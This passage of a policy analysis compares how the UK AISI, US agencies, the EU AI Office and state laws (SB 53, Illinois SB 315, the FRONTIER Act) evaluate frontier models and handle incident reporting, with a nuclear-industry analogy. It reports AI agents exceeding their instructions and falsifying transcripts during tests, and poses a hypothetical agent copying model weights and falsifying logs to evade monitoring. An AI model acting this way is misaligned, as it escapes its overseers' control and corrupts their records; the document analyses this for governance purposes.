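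AISI named the models and gave the number of runs for the two that misbehaved, which METR could not do in its survey of 44 incidents. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Those figures exaggerate the difference, because one agent took most of the actions during a long effort. Mythos 5 exceeded its instructions in nine of 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. This comparison is also unreliable, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

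The report also identifies specific mistakes by AISI. Staff had not reconsidered open internet access as models became more capable, and the runs had no live monitoring. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable without going beyond its scope. Outsiders might have traced the attack from public web pages, as the Swarm traces team later did with Hugging Face, but they could not have discovered the faulty prompt.

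AISI ran the tests on its own systems, so it already held the transcripts that METR had to request from OpenAI. But it was investigating itself, and in the same report it described itself as "a capable organisation with strong safety practices". It planned an independent review by METR, but the two had not agreed on the scope. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute had tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, as it had promised in August. AISI had paused its riskiest cyber tests in the meantime and could now resume most of its work. Its own statement was the only evidence readers had of these changes, though they could compare the list with the August promises.

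Parliament found AISI less forthcoming. In July the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI, business and the workforce. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, complained in a letter titled *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that AISI had not confirmed the meeting after almost two months. AISI published its own errors in August but had still not settled a date with MPs by the end of that month, so it is open mainly when it chooses to be.

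### AISI's dependence on Washington

AISI's access also depends on a government it doesn't answer to. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But on 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that no company had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch.

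On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reported that a senior American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Yet AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had told a parliamentary committee that AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Both statements can be true only if American agencies finished reviewing Astra before AISI received it.

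Anthropic's refusal to give AISI Mythos 5.1 seems unlikely to have been a response to AISI's August report, which had named Mythos 5 a few weeks earlier. AISI named OpenAI's model too and still got Astra, and the White House's request is enough to explain the refusal. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that he also conceded a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be realistic about how permanent any such outcome is.

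### The American centre and the unpublished framework

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under an earlier name, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, when NIST announced that the centre would give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that CAISI added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and had renegotiated the two older ones. The agreements let it test models for national security risks, including in classified environments, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

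President Trump's June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), assigns the design of the new review to the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects military networks; and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. They need only consult the Commerce Department, through NIST. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models".

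Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". Those partners can receive a model well before the public does, though news reports often described the period as 30 days before public release. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

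The order classifies the benchmarking process and provides for nondisclosure terms to protect the models. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the threshold for covered models is also classified. The order doesn't classify the framework, which sets the rules for the review. The White House finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but chose not to publish it. An official told Axios that the framework being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

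The primary documents do not show which companies take part. The order names none, and the White House would not say who had seen the framework. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) cites sources who said that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended a meeting about the framework on 4 August. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds Google and notes that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. A company that attended may therefore have signed up, declined or still be deciding.

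The little that is known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said that a covered model must be closed, meaning that the developer doesn't release its weights, have state-of-the-art capabilities, and pose national security risks, though the framework doesn't clearly define the last two terms. Officials from several agencies take part in the review, during which the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. The government encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they will release.

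Two of these choices weaken the review. Testing models when they are nearly finished misses their earlier internal use. Leaving out open models is harder to defend, because AISI found that recent ones matched the hacking skill of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A skill that subjects a closed model to a month of government review could appear in an open model half a year later, with no review under the framework and no way to recall the copies.

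Other American activity is more public but no more binding. In October, CAISI (by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), the NSA and CISA issued ten practices for responding to incidents in training and testing. The practices, which include notifying the government, are voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The White House Accord relies on auditors hired by the companies, which agreed on 3 December to engage them by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

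### What the American government can stop

Nothing in the June order may be read as requiring a licence or clearance before a model is released. CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models* points out that outsiders don't know what would happen after a worrying result. Under the order, a company could learn from the NSA that its model is dangerous and still release it.

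The order also leaves the agencies' considerable existing legal powers untouched. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The stated grounds were national security and a disputed flaw in the models' safeguards, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Anthropic suspended both models for every user rather than try to sort its customers by nationality. The department lifted the ban less than three weeks later. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called this a major change after recurring "flip-flopping".

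This episode makes the voluntary review look less voluntary. A developer that has watched the government take a rival's models off the market has good reason to cooperate, whatever the order promises about licences. The public also can't check the decision, because the government had published no threshold for comparing the two models.

### The Cato Institute's objection

Londoño (2026) argues against the secrecy in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that is generally sceptical of regulation. He thinks people want evaluations so that someone other than the developer can tell them whether its safety claims are true. If outsiders don't know who the evaluators are, what criteria they use or what they concluded, independent scholars can't verify anything and everyone has to take the word of the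 White House and the companies. People may also suspect that a model passed because of favouritism or failed because of a political grudge.

Londoño accepts that the government should hide details that would help someone mount a cyberattack, but he objects to hiding the rest, such as the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging it. His objection is mostly right. The benchmark's questions have to stay secret, and a precise threshold might reveal which attacks the NSA fears. But the government could publish the types of skill it tests, the agencies that take part and the steps of the procedure without exposing the questions.

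Londoño goes too far in claiming that a framework raising more questions than it answers is "worse than no framework at all." The NSA may find a dangerous skill in time for banks and hospitals to patch their software, which would make the public safer even if they never heard about it. His argument shows that the framework gives the public no grounds for reassurance, but not that the testing is useless.

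### The Commission's powers and the duty of confidentiality

The European Commission's power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. *Article 92* of the Act allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model either to check compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. A developer that refuses access faces a fine.

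The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission issues a decision that specifies the access it wants and a time limit. It may ask for source code, the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. It can request every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, which is more than OpenAI's assessors have. The Commission may also make the developer switch off logging that would record the tests. Otherwise the developer could read the questions and work out what the Commission suspects.

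This list covers code and machines but doesn't mention conversations with staff, which were so useful to METR and Redwood. The power is also limited by the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, according to the text on the Future of Life Institute's site. A model that a developer uses only on its own premises may therefore fall outside the definition. Mythos 5.1 probably does too, for as long as Anthropic offers it only to American organisations.

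The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider any contract they have had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, so it would have to consider the ties between OpenAI and its four embedded assessors. The developer may object to an expert but doesn't choose one. If the case is urgent and the Commission finds an apparent breach of the Act, it can keep the model off the market even before it opens formal proceedings. Neither AISI nor CAISI has a comparable power.

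The AI Act does not require the Commission to publish its evaluations, so the Commission could examine a model, including its weights, find it acceptable and tell nobody how it reached that view. Article 78 requires the Commission, and everyone else who applies the Act, to keep what they obtain confidential, including trade secrets and source code, and to protect investigations and national security. The outside experts have the same duty and must also follow the EU's general rule of professional secrecy.

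The duty still gives developers less control than an NDA does. Once the Commission has opened proceedings that could lead to a fine, it can require a company to justify each claim of secrecy, supply a clearly redacted version and briefly describe what each redaction hides. If the company fails to do so, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also disclose information that is confidential if there is an overriding interest in doing so. It must first give the company at least a week to object and, if the company objects, at least another week's notice. The final decision therefore rests with a public body, whereas OpenAI's assessors can appeal against a redaction only to OpenAI.

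### Which secrets governments need to keep

According to AISI, state-backed testers can draw on national security information, and working out in detail how a model might cause harm often requires highly sensitive knowledge of methods and enemies. This gives governments a reason for secrecy that private evaluators lack. For example, a test of whether a model could help attack a power grid is better if its designers know how the grid has nearly failed before, but a test that uses that knowledge has to stay secret.

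The American official who defended the request about AISI also said the government wants to secure its own systems before partners see a new model. That is a fair reason, but it applies only until the agencies have fixed the weaknesses in those systems.

The argument that secrecy keeps developers candid is weaker than it first appears. Developers who volunteer access can withdraw it, so an agency that embarrasses them risks losing it. AISI took that risk in August when it named both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it says it went on working closely with both. This is one case over a few months, but it is better evidence than a general fear that companies will stop talking. The Commission runs less risk because it can fine a company that refuses, though a reluctant company may hand over only what the decision lists.

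Official testers make mistakes, and secrecy hides them. AISI, the best-funded government-backed AI body according to Business Standard, ran tests with faulty prompts and gave agents unrestricted internet access. Similar faults in the NSA's benchmark could let a dangerous model escape review. The order lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but provides for no independent check of the benchmark. People with security clearance at another agency or on a congressional committee could check it confidentially.

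Political influence is harder to detect than a faulty test. Between June and September, the Trump administration banned foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, lifted the ban, privately wrote the rules for reviewing future models, and asked American companies to keep new models from British testers. Each step may have had a sound security reason. Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. If the White House published its criteria and a dated list of the models it had reviewed, outsiders could at least see whether it treated similar companies alike.

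## Laws that require audits, incident reports and publication

The US federal government tests frontier models only with the developers' consent, but three states now require developers to keep safety records and disclose some of them. California enacted the first of these laws in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most provisions of Illinois' SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, take effect the same day, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The three laws share a template, with much the same definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would apply most of this template nationally. The European Union's AI Act imposes comparable duties on developers that sell there, and its Code of Practice sets out those duties in detail.

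### Safety frameworks and release reports

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help from the model with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision, or the model's escape from control.

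SB 53 requires the developer to follow its framework, review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with reasons. The framework must describe the developer's approach to outside assessment, but the law doesn't require any, so a developer could apparently comply by stating that it plans very little.

A second document, the transparency report, is due by the day a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. In it, large developers must summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far third-party evaluators took part. A system card containing this information is enough. Illinois also accepts system cards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, so one document can probably serve both states.

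Developers do not have to publish a transparency report for a model they use only internally, but a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. They are confidential, and only staff with a specific need to know may read them.

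Developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, but they need to publish summaries only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### Incident reports

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
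2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. The Office may pass it to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The public can't obtain it, because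 SB 53 exempts it from the state's public-records law. They can expect only anonymised, aggregated information in a yearly report, starting in 2027.

Goyal and colleagues state that the Hugging Face attack did not trigger mandatory reporting because SB 53 defines critical incidents so narrowly. The wording leaves some room for argument, since a model's deception can count if it occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents falsified their transcripts during a test of hacking skill, which was not designed to elicit that kind of deception. But the developer is the first to decide whether the deception demonstrated enough risk, so a company that would rather not report has a respectable legal argument for not doing so.

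New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. In Illinois the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and the report goes to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. The shorter deadline helps officials only with incidents that meet the legal definition. Since Illinois closely follows California's definitions, an attack like the one on Hugging Face could go unreported there too.

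The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would close much of this gap. It also sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, but it would require reports of any theft of weights or loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive them.

The EU Code's reporting deadlines depend on the type of harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights. They have ten days for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The later reports are valuable because a developer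 rarely understands an incident within five days. California permits an amended report but doesn't require one.

### Audits

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor with no financial interest in the company every year, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* explains that the auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended.

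The developer must publish a summary within 30 days. According to Carahsoft, it must also publish a redacted copy of the full report, but MS Law Group mentions the redacted copy only as something regulators receive. In both accounts, regulators receive a version that the developer has redacted.

An audit of this kind checks whether a company has kept its own promises. A vague framework is easier to comply with than one that commits to specific tests and deadlines, so the audits could discourage precise commitments. The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly compliance audit much like Illinois' for every large developer, and would address this problem by adding a second, more demanding review for "very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. They would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the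 Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework is adequate.

The verifier would report at least every six months, covering internal use as well as released models. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the text before an official read it. The developer would have 14 days to set out its corrective actions, and the verifier would have another seven days to judge whether they were sufficient. The bill would also require the verifier to describe any material limit on its access, whereas OpenAI's assessors have a contractual right to make similar disclosures.

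The standard for passing is less satisfactory. A framework would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Verifiers would have to weigh, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass death. Their technical training doesn't prepare them for that, so two competent verifiers could disagree about the same evidence.

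California's SB 53 sets out what developers must disclose. In 2026 the state added two laws about the people who check developers, SB 813 on independent verification and AB 1405 on the registration of AI auditors.

The EU Code asks for external evaluators to have "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues, not the Commission, propose matching these terms to their three levels of access. They suggest that black-box access might suit a minor update, grey-box access a significant jump in capability, and white-box access a step-change or a release decision that depends on the evaluation's result.

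The European Commission has started with the evaluators' credentials. At a workshop on 15 July 2026, its AI Office showed experts from 19 organisations a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which the Commission published in October, states that evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The AI Office says the document reflects its current views, which may change.

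### Redactions and penalties

SB 53 lets a developer redact published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These disclosures are useful because readers at least learn that something is missing and why. But SB 53 sets up no procedure for testing the justification.

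Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary, the federal Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could challenge a redaction in a verifier's report as too broad. Ordinary readers could not bring a challenge. The Under Secretary would have 30 days to review the redaction, if necessary by reading the unredacted report in private. The bill would also allow redactions that protect a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms", a ground that California's law lacks. Those mechanisms are what the verifier examines, so a developer could use this ground to remove much of the report's substance.

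California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also report incidents. For the smallest company that can be fined, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Illinois and New York raise the maximum to $3 million for repeat violations. The European maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and is the only one in force that rises with a company's turnover. The FRONTIER Act's $1 million penalty would apply for each day a violation continued.

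| Duty | Deadline | Who may read the full version | What the public gets | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: framework and transparency report | Changes to the framework within 30 days; transparency report by release | The developer | The documents, with redactions explained | $1 million per violation |
| California: incident report | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services and officials it informs | Anonymised yearly information | $1 million per violation |
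| Illinois: audit | Yearly from 2028; published within 30 days | Developer and auditor | A summary and, on Carahsoft's account, a redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois: incident report | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Anonymised, aggregated information | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New York: incident report | 72 hours | State officials | No individual report | $1 million, then $3 million |
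| EU: model report with external evaluation | By release | AI Office | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |
| EU: incident report | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | AI Office and national authorities | No set duty to publish | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed): verifier's assessment | At least every six months; published within 30 days | Under Secretary; Attorney General on request | A summary and a redacted report | $1 million per day |
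| FRONTIER Act (proposed): incident report | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Under Secretary and participating state attorneys general | Anonymised yearly information | $1 million per day |

### One incident under each law

Suppose that on Monday 6 March 2028 a very large developer, which operates in all three states and sells its models in Europe, finds that one of its agents has copied a model's weights to a rented server. The agent did this during ordinary coding work, not a test, and falsified its activity log to hide the transfer. Staff shut down the server that afternoon, and nobody is hurt.

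In California, the theft of the weights isn't a critical safety incident, because no one died or was injured. The false log might be one, if the developer concludes that the deception demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer must then report it to the Office of Emergency Services by 21 March. A journalist who asks for the report won't get it, but the public will learn of the incident through an anonymised yearly report. If the developer concludes that the risk was not materially greater, it need not file an incident report, though the episode may still appear in its next summary on internal use, which is also confidential.

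New York and Illinois officials would learn of the deception by 9 March if the developer judges it serious enough under those states' similar definitions. The public may also learn something from Illinois's annual audit. If the developer broke its own framework, for instance by giving the agent access that the framework forbids, the next audit should find this and the published summary may mention it. If the framework did not cover agents' access to weights, the auditor may have nothing to report.

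Under the EU Code, the theft of weights is enough to trigger a report. The developer sends the AI Office a first report by 11 March, followed by updates and a final report. The Office therefore learns far more than any state official, but the developer has no specific duty to tell the public. If the agent had stolen an internal prototype instead of a model on sale, the AI Act might not have covered the incident.

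If Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the Under Secretary would know about the incident by 9 March, and there would be no dispute about whether it qualified. If the verifier concluded that its last favourable assessment no longer held, it would have seven days to send a supplemental report. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's use, even inside the company.

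The bill requires publication of the verifier's regular reports but not its supplemental ones. The public might therefore have to wait until early October for the next regular report, and the developer could redact the passage on how the agent evaded its monitor. A final suspension order would be public, with redactions, but a provisional order, which could last 45 days, would not have to be published.

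Neither SB 53 nor the bill would require the developer to tell the server's owner. They also wouldn't require it to tell the victim in a case like the July attack, although other laws on data breaches might apply. Hugging Face told the public about that attack three days after it ended, sooner than the public would have learned of it under any of these laws.

### Cost and the supply of auditors

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, makes the broadest argument about cost. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers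 every kind of state AI law, so it is almost no help in working out the cost of an audit or an incident report.

CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, said at a panel on 1 December that inconsistent rules weigh most on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Supporters of the frontier laws reply that the laws do not cover small businesses. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the Act focuses on "only the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. The reply is convincing, and on Brundage and colleagues' estimates, the most basic audit would cost about 0.1 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that Illinois will require to have one.

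A shortage of auditors could hurt developers more than the fees. The opinion newsletter Amuse on X, which favours a single national law, warns that if very few organisations qualify as verifiers, the queue for them could do "the work a ban would have done". The bill gives some grounds for this concern, because the duty to retain a verifier would begin a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with spare capacity, even if no second one existed. The EU Code excuses a developer that has made reasonable efforts and found nobody, but the bill has no such exception.

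Its sponsors foresaw the problem. Verifiers could subcontract to specialists, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the market's capacity and independence. A temporary extension for developers that can show they are waiting for a verifier would solve most of the remaining problem. The Code's full exemption is riskier because a developer may not search hard for an evaluator it doesn't want.

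Capture, in which auditors come to serve the companies they audit, is harder to prevent. Under both the Illinois law and the federal bill, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. The bill forbids any financial interest between a developer and its compliance auditor and any payment that depends on the result, and it requires verifiers to disclose their funding. A verifier would also have a reason to report problems, because it could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the fault and recommended a sufficient remedy. However, people harmed in a catastrophe could sue it only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so it would face little liability for carelessness.

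Strict independence rules also worsen the shortage, because many people who know how to examine a frontier model have worked for a developer or depend on one for access. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review instead and has said third-party audits alone are not enough, according to Amuse on X. Government examiners would not depend on developers for fees, but the government would have to recruit from the same small group of experts.

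### State laws and the federal bill

The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws since December 2025, when an executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on safety plans and incident reports, and called the bill unfixable. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, so whether state AI laws stand depends on the courts and Congress.

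Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers regarding risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said this would federalise the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

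Under the bill, states might be unable to enforce their reporting duties for some months before the federal ones begin. The bar on state rules has no delayed start date, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the federal incident reporting system, and developers would have a year before their first compliance audit. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement starts.

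Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November, but the elections that month gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and add audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Her outline of 19 November also calls for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only less protective state laws. She had not released the full text by the end of November. Unless the bill passes before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

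Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) observes that a federal floor raises the question of who decides which law is more protective. California's 15-day deadline is weaker than a federal limit of 72 hours. But a state might demand a fuller public report on fewer kinds of incident, and a court would then have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause. Comparing them clause by clause would preserve more protection, but companies would have to follow a mix of state and federal rules, which Schruers wants to avoid.

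The state laws already allow federal rules to replace some of their requirements. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and developers that follow it then meet the state's reporting requirement. Illinois has a similar process that also covers risk mitigation and audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. If Congress set a strong federal standard, developers could therefore file one report instead of several, and Congress would not have to override the state laws.

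## Confidential safety reporting in nuclear power and aviation

California, New York and Illinois keep individual incident reports from the public, and so do parts of the safety systems in nuclear power and aviation. Both industries have used confidential review for decades, and researchers often recommend them as models for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of how scholars use the comparison, notes their interest in how the two industries report and investigate incidents, and calls the work on domestic safety rules "quite optimistic". But both industries keep only some information confidential, and public bodies also inspect, investigate and publish.

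### How INPO inspects and grades plants

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission on the accident reported that meeting the government's requirements was not enough, according to the GAO, the audit office of Congress. The commission wanted the industry to set and police its own standards. The companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, continued to write the rules, inspect plants and fine companies for violations, and it publishes its inspection reports.

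INPO collects data from the plants on everything from single components to the number of unplanned events. As the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) explains, a station with three reactors can compare them with one another and with the rest of the industry. Teams that include experienced staff from other companies visit each plant, usually about every two years. If they find a large enough gap, INPO tells the plant what to improve. It also gives the plant an overall grade from 1 (best) to 5, which the public does not see.

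The grade matters because other chief executives hear it. Claims Journal (2010) reported that chief executives of the nuclear companies met several times a year and had to attend a meeting on the evaluations, where those with poorly performing plants had to answer for them. Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, said he always had a clear idea of what was going on at the company's Cook nuclear plant, but less so at two of its coal-fired units. An executive can't dismiss his peers' criticism as the view of people who have never run a plant, as he can a regulator's.

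INPO's findings also affect what companies pay for insurance. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that a company must belong to INPO to buy a policy from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer owned by its policyholders. NEIL uses INPO's inspections to set its terms and premiums, so a bad evaluation can raise a plant's premiums even if the public never hears about it.

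*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of INPO, is named for the nuclear companies' motive for regulating themselves. After Three Mile Island, they realised that one careless operator could destroy public support for all of them. Drawing on Rees, Trout calls the result an unusually effective case of industry self-regulation. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and wants the government to require such insurance, so the nuclear precedent serves his interests. A bigger problem for his argument is that the NRC also became stricter after the accident. The plants never operated under INPO without the NRC, so the industry's record cannot show how much of the improvement came from confidential review.

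### When private pressure failed

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down its Peach Bottom plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant privately for years, but the company's executives had not fixed the problems. Peer pressure had failed to change the habits of the plant's staff and managers, the kind of problem INPO existed to solve.

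INPO eventually turned to the regulator. Trout, citing Rees, writes that INPO brought about the dismissal of a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer by leaking damning information to the NRC. To do this, INPO had to break the confidentiality it normally kept. The owner appears to have been Philadelphia Electric, whose two top executives left in 1988.

Trout also cites research by Gunningham and Rees suggesting that self-regulation lasts only under a constant threat of stricter government rules. The Peach Bottom case supports this, since the company's executives could tolerate a bad grade but not a regulator that could keep the plant closed. OpenAI's embedded assessors have no regulator with similar power to back them. If the company ignores a finding, Transluce can go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, but no American agency has a standing power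 to shut down a model based on what the committee hears.

### The lawsuit over INPO's reports

INPO also writes analyses of particular events at plants, based partly on candid comments from employees. It sends these analyses to its members, and since 1982 has also sent them to the NRC, on the understanding that nobody will pass them on without INPO's consent. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, requested copies under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused, and the group sued.

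In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), a case that lasted eight years, the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four. It held that commercial information given voluntarily to the government is confidential if the provider would not customarily release it. The majority thought it common sense that companies would stop cooperating if the government betrayed their confidence. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Department of Justice, *The Critical Mass Distinction Under Exemption 4*, 1993).

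The ruling kept the reports secret without establishing that secrecy makes people more candid. In 1991 a smaller panel of the same court had asked for testimony from ordinary plant employees on whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO. The full court set that decision aside and adopted a general rule under which the NRC no longer had to prove this. This was a missed opportunity to test a claim that is also used to justify much of the secrecy in AI reviews.

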